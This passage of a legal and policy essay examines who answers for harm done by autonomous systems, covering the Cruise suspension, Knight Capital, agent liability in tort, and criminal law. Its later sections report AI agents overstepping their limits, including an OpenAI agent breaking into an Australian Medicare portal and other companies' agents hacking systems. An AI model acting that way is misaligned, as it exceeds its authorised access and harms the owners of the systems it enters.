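The DMV went much further in 2023 against Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, and police had still not found them months later. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, effective immediately.

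The department gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also concluded that the employees had not mentioned the dragging. A regulator that judges a fleet's safety depends heavily on evidence the company holds, so it has good reason to treat misleading information as a separate ground for suspension.

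The suspension did more visible damage to Cruise within two months than the fines did in a year. Two days after it, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. The financial penalties came in 2024 and totaled about $2.1 million: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was only part of the reason. GM also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

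### What a week off the road costs

An example with invented numbers shows when each penalty should change a company's behaviour. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis, and each brings in $150 a day more than the company would save by parking it. A software fault makes the fleet break a traffic rule 400 times a year. Police ticket one violation in ten, at $300 each. Fixing the fault would cost $300,000 in engineers' time.

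The company can expect fines of 400 × 0.1 × $300 = $12,000 a year. A week's suspension would cost it 1,000 × $150 × 7 = $1,050,000. If p is the probability that the fault will lead to such a suspension within the year, a company that cares only about this year's money will fix the fault when

$12,000 + ($1,050,000 × p) > $300,000,

which means when p is above about 27%. If there were no prospect of suspension, the fine would have to rise from $300 to $7,500 a ticket before the repair paid for itself.

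| Invented scenario | Expected fines | Expected cost of suspension | Does fixing the fault pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tickets, 10% chance of suspension | $12,000 | $105,000 | No |
| 40 tickets, 50% chance of suspension | $12,000 | $525,000 | Yes, because of the suspension |
| 1,200 tickets, 10% chance of suspension | $360,000 | $105,000 | Yes, because of the fines |

Ordinary fines can therefore work if violations are frequent, cameras catch most of them and the repair is cheap. Suspension works better against rare but dangerous faults, as long as the company believes the regulator will use it. In the first row, the regulator can suspend but seldom does, so the company reasonably takes the risk.

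A fixed-length suspension can also fail. If the company had only 100 cars, a week off the road would cost it $105,000, and waiting out the week would be cheaper than paying for the repair. A young company that loses money on every ride might save money by parking its cars, although its investors would probably lose patience.

California's restriction on Waymo avoids this problem because it has no end date. Waymo has to satisfy the DMV or give up driverless freeway rides in the state, so it must weigh the cost of a repair against everything it hopes to earn from those rides. A restriction also protects people before it changes anyone's incentives, because a driverless car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, even if its owner is willing to pay the fine.

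### Safe driving stops too

A restriction that keeps every driverless Waymo off the freeway also stops trips that would have been safe. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. It also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. If that advantage holds on freeways, some passengers are now less safe because they have gone back to cars with human drivers.

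Those figures are weaker evidence against the ban than they may seem. They cover all of Waymo's driving, and Waymo had offered public freeway rides for less than a year in total. Average crash rates are also a poor measure of the risk of a rare event, such as a car driving at speed into a lane where people are working on foot. The DMV had good reason to act before a car hit a worker.

It could perhaps have acted more narrowly by banning only night-time trips. Highway crews often close lanes at night, so this might have prevented many of the incidents, though it would have done nothing about daytime closures. California already has a very narrow tool, which lets local emergency officials declare an area off limits during an incident. Companies must then direct their cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This works well for a fire or a burst water main, but for a fault that could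 appear at any roadworks in the state, officials would have to declare every site off limits.

### Blocking trades before they happen

The DMV's order took effect two days after the incidents of 9 November. That is fast for a government department but too slow for trading software, which can ruin a company in less than an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has therefore made brokers responsible for stopping the software.

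A trader generally needs a broker to reach an American stock exchange. Before 2010, some brokers let customers' programs send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identification, without any checks. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, compared this to giving your car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive unaccompanied.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker to have automatic controls that screen orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its size, price or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must run these controls directly, even when a customer's software generates the orders. The broker can block a trade without finding out who wrote the program or why it placed the order.

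The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. A technician installing new code on the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders had missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg on again. It was designed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once the full order was filled. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

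Nobody at Knight chose to make those trades, and the staff were slow to understand them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg there too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block further orders.

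The SEC could base its case on the missing controls, without proving that anyone meant to do harm. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. That was less than 3% of its trading loss, so the accident probably frightened other brokers more than the penalty did. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year. The case also shows the weakness of relying on a gatekeeper, because Knight had a legal duty to install these controls and had not done it properly.

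### Agents that never needed a permit

Suspending permission works when the holder needs it and stops operating without it. A common American estimate is that up to three quarters of people with suspended licences keep driving. But Waymo obeys suspensions because its cars are easy to spot and it has a large business to lose.

An ownerless agent on a rented server has no permit that a regulator could suspend. It needs computing power and a way to pay for it, and in most places neither requires official permission. Lawmakers could introduce licences for software agents, but an agent whose owner has died or vanished has nobody to apply for one.

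The market access rule has more reach, since a broker can block an agent's orders even if nobody knows who owns the agent. But the rule only works when the agent trades through a broker. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can trade without one on a decentralised exchange, where a program on a blockchain carries out the trades. A regulator may be able to intervene only when the agent tries to exchange its coins for dollars, because the companies that offer that service generally need a licence.

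## Who pays when an agent causes harm on its own?

Suspending a permit can stop an agent from causing more harm, but it does not compensate anyone for harm already done. To be compensated, a victim usually has to sue someone on a legal ground that fits what the agent did.

Suppose a restaurant in California tells an AI agent to buy ice for a Saturday party at the lowest price. Ice is cheapest per kilogram in bulk, so the agent orders five tonnes. It also chooses night delivery without a signature, which saves another $30. The ice melts in the yard behind the restaurant, and the water runs into the basement of the bookshop next door, where it ruins $40,000 worth of books. Nobody at the restaurant asked for five tonnes of ice or knew it was coming.

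Agents already make small purchasing mistakes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

The restaurant probably has to pay for the ice. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviews it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that an order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and acts within its scope. But the bookseller has no contract with anyone involved, so the claim for the books has to come from tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between strangers.

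### Why the software is not an employee

If a human employee had ordered the ice, the bookseller would have a fairly simple claim against the restaurant. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The bookseller would have to show that the buyer was an employee, committed a tort such as negligence, and ordered the ice as part of the job. The restaurant would then owe the $40,000, even if it had chosen and trained the buyer carefully.

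Respondeat superior is part of agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of case law that American courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one, the "agent", will act on behalf of the other, the "principal", and under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything in this sense. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus, though "at present" leaves room for change and some scholars already disagree.

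Respondeat superior fails in the ice case because no employee of the restaurant committed a tort. The software has no legal duty to the bookseller, so it can't be negligent. The bookseller must instead prove that the restaurant itself did something wrong, which is harder. A restaurant may therefore reduce its liability by replacing its human buyer with software, even if the software makes more mistakes. Kolt quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who object that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by making this substitution.

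Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes that courts treat the software as though it were an agent, but only to make its human principal pay. The principal would be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful. Lior's main reason is that the law can motivate only the principal to prevent accidents and to decide how much to use the software.

It is hard to identify the principal in this analogy. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, which fits poorly with the "many hands" behind an AI agent. A principal's liability for an agent's torts also depends on how much control the principal has, so a restaurant that let its software order anything might have a better defence than one that checked each order. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that this would give operators a reason not to control their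 programs. Kolt would prefer to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. Those questions give better incentives, but their answers could be different parties. The restaurant could have easily prevented the flood by limiting the size of orders, while the company that made the agent probably has more money.

### The chatbot at Air Canada

Courts can avoid the problem by treating the software's actions as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for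 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", which it took to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". (That phrase was the tribunal's, though press reports later attributed it to the airline.) The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

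*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is weak authority. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to examine how the airline had tested the software before finding that it had not taken reasonable care. A company with good testing records might do better.

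The bookseller could still use *Moffatt* for part of the claim, because the restaurant could hardly deny that the order for five tonnes of ice was its own. But Moffatt was a customer who relied on what the company said. The bookseller had no dealings with the restaurant and so would have to prove carelessness in some other way.

### When the software company is the agent

Agency law works better when the supposed agent is a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants through Workday, a maker of personnel software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*.

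American discrimination law applies to employers and "any agent" of an employer. A federal court in California decided that Workday was not an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an agent, because customers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

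Lin distinguished Workday from a company that makes a spreadsheet program, which an employer then uses to filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet company would not be the employer's agent, because the employer makes the decision. Chang argues that the same reasoning protects the publisher of an open-source model, since an employer who downloads it delegates nothing to the publisher. California employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 define "agent" to cover those who perform an employer's functions on its behalf, including through automated systems.

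Mobley has not yet won. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reported. The court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal. In June, according to the law firm FMG Law, the court ruled on another motion to dismiss and allowed claims that the software may disadvantage disabled people by relying on indicators such as gaps in employment. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a final ruling on the merits. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment, where a judge can decide it without a trial, within the next few years.

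A win for Mobley would help the bookseller only a little. Discrimination law makes an employer's agent directly liable, but ordinary tort law doesn't make a software company liable just because it acts for a restaurant. The bookseller would still have to prove that the company was negligent or sold a defective product.

### Was anyone careless?

To win a negligence claim, the bookseller must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. The restaurant is the obvious defendant, because it gave the agent a payment card without limiting what the agent could buy. The bookseller could also sue the software company for building an agent that didn't check whether an order made sense.

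In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described carelessness as a comparison of costs. A defendant is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the restaurant $200 a year in staff time to approve every order above $500. If the chance of a $40,000 accident is 1% a year, then P × L is $400 and the restaurant should have checked. If the chance is only 0.25%, P × L is $100 and the restaurant was not careless, at least as far as this accident is concerned. A limit on orders would prevent other accidents too, so the full calculation would favour the bookseller more.

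The parties will probably argue mostly about P, that is, about whether the harm was foreseeable. The restaurant can say that nobody expects software to order five tonnes of ice. The bookseller can reply that the restaurant only had to foresee the general kind of accident, such as damage from an absurdly large order. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers know or ought to know that such harm can happen, because there are published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. The restaurant's defence therefore gets weaker each year, though a small restaurant may reasonably have read less about AI than a bank has.

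Causation is easier to prove against the restaurant than against the software company. If the restaurant had required approval for large orders, somebody would have seen the five-tonne order and cancelled it. The bookseller can argue this without knowing why the agent placed the order. To win against the software company, the bookseller may have to show that different training or testing would have prevented the order. That requires access to the company's records and an expert to interpret them, who could easily cost more than the books were worth.

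If the restaurant had built the agent itself, it would be the defendant on both theories and couldn't blame a supplier.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

In California, the restaurant can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose the five tonnes on its own, and neither can the software company. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

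The legislature acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, and cited *Moffatt* as an example of a failed attempt. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained.

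A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, use other affirmative defences, and argue that another person or entity was partly at fault. The restaurant could argue that the delivery company shouldn't have left five tonnes of ice in a yard overnight, or that the bookseller had ignored a crack in the basement wall. It presumably can't ask a jury to assign 60% of the fault to the agent, because software is neither a person nor an entity. In California each defendant at fault is liable for the whole economic loss, so the bookseller could collect the $40,000, minus any share that was the bookseller's own fault, from whichever defendant had the money.

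The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than its supporters hoped. The restaurant can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments are similar, since an agent's autonomy is much of what makes it unpredictable. The statute also doesn't create a new ground for suing, so the bookseller still has to prove every element of negligence or find another claim.

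### Is the agent a defective product?

American product liability law applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. The bookseller would have to show that the software company sold a product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect injured someone or damaged property other than the product itself. The bookseller doesn't need to have bought the software.

Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, so whether it counts as a product is unsettled. They seem increasingly willing to apply product liability law to it. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

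Liability also depends on the kind of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. The seller is liable for such a defect even if it took every possible care. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which raises many of the same questions as negligence. For an agent that can spend money, a built-in limit on unusual orders is a fairly obvious alternative design. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

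*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the bookseller if, say, the agent had been trained on millions of purchases of office supplies but almost none of goods that can melt. The software company could reply that it chose the data on purpose, so any defect is in the design. That reply seems strong if the company selected the data carefully, but weaker if the data contained errors it didn't know about.

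A restaurant chain that built the agent for its own use would probably not face product liability under American law, because it did not sell the agent. A product liability claim is also weaker if someone changes the agent after the sale. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that product law generally limits a manufacturer's responsibility for later modifications and misuse that it could not reasonably foresee. The developer of an open-source agent that strangers have altered many times would therefore have a good argument against liability.

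*Agents of Chaos* mentions that scholars have also proposed unjust enrichment claims against developers. If such a claim succeeds, the court makes the company give up profits it gained unfairly at someone else's expense. This might matter for a developer that profits from millions of small harms, but the software company's profit on one order of ice would barely pay to replace a single book.

### Europe's new rules

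The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble mentions AI systems. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

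A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

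The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. This would help a claimant who can see that an agent behaved absurdly but can't explain how the model produced that behaviour.

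More parties can be sued than in the United States. Someone who builds a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so a restaurant chain that builds its own agent would be covered. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and online marketplaces are also liable in some circumstances. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

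Even so, a bookseller in Paris would lose this claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property they use exclusively for professional purposes, such as a shop's stock. A neighbour who kept her own furniture in the same basement could claim for it. The directive also gives no claim against the restaurant if the restaurant merely used somebody else's agent. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

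### Liability without fault or defect

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Whoever carries out the activity pays for harm of the kind that makes it dangerous.

Using software to buy ice clearly doesn't justify strict liability. Using an agent to run a chemical plant might, but the reason would be the plant, regardless of who or what ran it. As agents become more common, it will also be harder to argue that using one is unusual. A court or legislature that wanted strict liability for ordinary agents would have to create it, perhaps along the lines Lior suggests.

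*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a way for tort law to compensate people when complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish. Strict liability helps more with foreseeability than with causation, since the victim normally still has to show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm. It would be enough in the ice case, where the order clearly led to the flooded basement and the only real dispute is about fault.

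The main economic argument against strict liability is that it can discourage useful activity. If a restaurant must pay for every accident its agent causes while much of the benefit goes to other people, it may use the agent too little. Herbosch calls this "benefit externalization" and considers it one of the few ways AI poses a distinct challenge. The argument is much stronger for an AI that diagnoses infectious diseases than for one that saves a restaurant a little money on ice.

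| Ground for the claim | One firm builds and runs the agent | Developer and deployer differ, both known | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Fails unless courts treat software like an employee | Same problem, plus a dispute over who the principal is | No employer to sue |
| Negligence | Works if the harm was foreseeable | Works against a careless party, but proof may cost more than the loss | No known person who was careless |
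| US product liability | Usually fails, because the firm sold nothing | May work against the developer, if software is a product and had a defect | No known seller |
| EU directive | Covers the firm, for damage to people and private property | Covers the developer, and sometimes importers or marketplaces | Usually fails, unless a known company imported or sold the agent |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Only if the activity itself is abnormally dangerous | Same, against whoever carries on the activity | No known person carrying on the activity |

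### Does existing law do enough?

Scholars disagree about how much of this needs to change. Herbosch thinks AI mostly resembles products that tort law already handles, so the law needs refinements but no overhaul. He compares uncertainty about causation to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some American courts award damages in these cases for the lost chance of recovery. If better testing would have prevented 40% of orders like the one for ice, a similar rule would give the bookseller 40% of $40,000, or $16,000. But courts have mostly confined this approach to medical cases, so the bookseller could not count on it.

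Desai and Riedl are also optimistic, partly for technical reasons. An agent usually acts through interfaces that other companies control, and those companies can limit what it does. For example, an ice supplier's ordering system could reject a first order of five tonnes from a small restaurant. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to respect duties like those of human agents, such as loyalty. These measures would prevent some accidents, but they don't determine who pays for the rest.

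*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that tort law assumes either a simple tool under a person's control or an autonomous being that is itself a legal person. An AI agent fits neither description because it is autonomous but not a legal person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues that when an agent makes its own choices, the link between a human decision and a particular act weakens, and the manufacturer finds it harder to foresee what the agent will do. This may leave neither the user nor the manufacturer liable to the victim.

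The optimists seem right about the ice case. The restaurant chose to use the agent, could easily have limited it, and can be found next door. The critics have a better case when the deployer took sensible precautions, the harm was strange, and the only evidence is inside a model that its developer can't fully explain. Europe's presumptions about defects and causation address part of that problem, and an American court or legislature could adopt similar ones without deciding what kind of thing an AI agent is.

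Neither side's doctrines help much with an ownerless agent. Suppose the ice came from an agent that a catering company once used, and that kept placing orders from its own wallet after the company dissolved. California lets people sue a dissolved company's former shareholders for up to the amount they received when it closed, but generally only within four years of the dissolution. After that, the bookseller would probably have nobody left to sue, even if the agent's wallet still held enough money to replace the books. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims when every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, but doesn't require them to.

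## Can anyone be guilty when only software acted?

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get unpublished data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

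The victim of an intrusion can sue for money, though with the same difficulties the bookseller faced, but many people would also want somebody prosecuted. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who spoke about the Hugging Face attack at a US Senate hearing in September. Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. But unlike an employee, software can't intend anything under the law.

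### Why intent matters

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had taken old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them at a profit of $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he honestly believed this. A person who makes such a mistake is not guilty of theft, though he may owe the government the value of the metal.

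The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have borrowed from, ranks four states of mind. People act purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't.

Software causes no special difficulty when a human uses it to commit a crime on purpose. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction, because he had intended to enter the computers without authorisation and the prosecution didn't have to prove that he also intended the damage. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted an agent to enter the Medicare portal.

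### How a company can have a guilty mind

Like software, a corporation has no mind, and lawyers once doubted that it could commit a crime. The Supreme Court largely settled that question for federal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). A traffic manager at the railroad had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar refiner. Under a federal statute, what a railroad's employees did in the course of their work counted as the railroad's own acts. The company objected that this punished innocent shareholders. The Court replied that corporations handled most of the country's commerce, so immunity would remove the only effective way to control abuses.

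Federal courts now generally convict a company if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This doctrine, the criminal version of respondeat superior, fails when only software acted, for the same reason it failed in the ice case. As *Operational Agency* points out, it presupposes a guilty human whose intent a court can impute to the company.

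Prosecutors have had some success in cases where no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, and the bank had to pay a $1.24 million fine.

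A prosecutor might try the same theory against OpenAI. Perhaps one employee knew that the agent had internet access, and a second knew that it was an internal version without the safeguards usual in public models. A third may have known that earlier agents had ignored restrictions. Together, these facts would show that the company knew of a risk, but not that it knew about the break-in, which OpenAI's security team seems to have found only in a retrospective review and had documented by 12 August. The company's logs presumably recorded the intrusion as it happened, but the bank case counted what employees knew, so a log that nobody had read probably wouldn't count.

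Courts are also wary of combining several innocent states of mind into a guilty one. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge of fraud this way, even in a civil case.

The third doctrine lets prosecutors charge an executive who took no part in the offence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

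An AI executive who could have ordered better safeguards is in a position that resembles Park's. But this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine applies only to offences that don't require intent, such as the food-safety offence in Park's case. It can't make an executive guilty of an intentional intrusion for failing to supervise.

When prosecutors can't attribute a mental state to the company, they may charge the nearest human instead. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Operational Agency* recounts that prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been distracted and had a duty to watch the road. But the driver hadn't designed the software or decided how Uber would test it, and an empty robotaxi has no safety driver to charge.

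### Offences without intent

Legislatures can remove the need to prove a state of mind by creating strict liability offences, for which the prosecutor only has to prove the act. If a fully automated warehouse shipped food contaminated by mice, its owner could be guilty even if no human had handled the food or known about the mice.

American courts accept strict liability offences mostly for regulatory matters with light penalties. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant faced up to ten years in prison for possessing an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew what the rifle could do, because it would not assume that Congress wanted to imprison people who had no idea they were breaking the law. A strict liability offence of computer intrusion would raise the same objection, because it could apply to someone who followed a misleading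 link to a page that its owner had meant to keep private.

Britain holds companies liable for failing to prevent some financial crimes. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if an "associated person" pays a bribe to benefit it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has applied to large organisations since September 2025. The prosecution doesn't need to show that any director knew of the fraud, but the company has a defence if it proves that its precautions were reasonable.

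This approach would suit AI agents well, but the present offences probably don't cover them. The 2023 Act treats employees, agents and subsidiaries as associated persons, along with any other person who performs services for the company. An AI purchasing agent performs a service in the ordinary sense, but "person" in a British statute normally means a human being or a body such as a company, and software is neither. Even if a court read "person" to include software, the associated person must also have committed the underlying fraud, which generally requires dishonesty, so the prosecutor would still have to prove a state of mind.

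Parliament could solve this by making it an offence to fail to prevent software from doing what would be a crime if a human did it intentionally. It would also have to add computer intrusion, which the 2023 Act doesn't cover.

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. The Code's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI's staff substantially contributed to the Medicare breach by running the agent, and use the company's culture to prove intention.

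The second half of that argument looks hard to prove. Running an internal agent without the usual safeguards may show that OpenAI tolerated risk, but a jury would need evidence that it tolerated break-ins. The company's search through billions of agent runs for past incidents suggests it did not, though its slow disclosure counts against it. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the corporate-culture provisions, so it is hard to predict how a court would apply them to software.

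### The American hacking statute

The Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions were not isolated. Besides the Anthropic incidents, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report from September, describes a Meta model that hacked another company and a similar disclosure by Google. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also listed attacks on the US departments of Commerce and Education and on the SEC, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

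The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Johnson quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". In the Medicare case, they would have to be ready to prove that somebody knew those facts on 19 June, and what OpenAI's staff learned in August would not meet that requirement.

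Former officials disagree about whether prosecutors could still bring a case. Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The hacking statute's recklessness provision covers someone who intentionally enters a computer and then recklessly damages it, so it doesn't fit a company that was reckless about whether its agent would enter a computer at all. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

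Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, takes the opposite view. Kajunju argues that the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this, but that after the second, third or fourth incident, another one is at least "knowing".

An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a company runs 100 million agent tests a year and one in 25 million ends in a break-in. It should expect four break-ins, and if the tests are independent the chance of at least one is

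1 − e^(−4) ≈ 98%.

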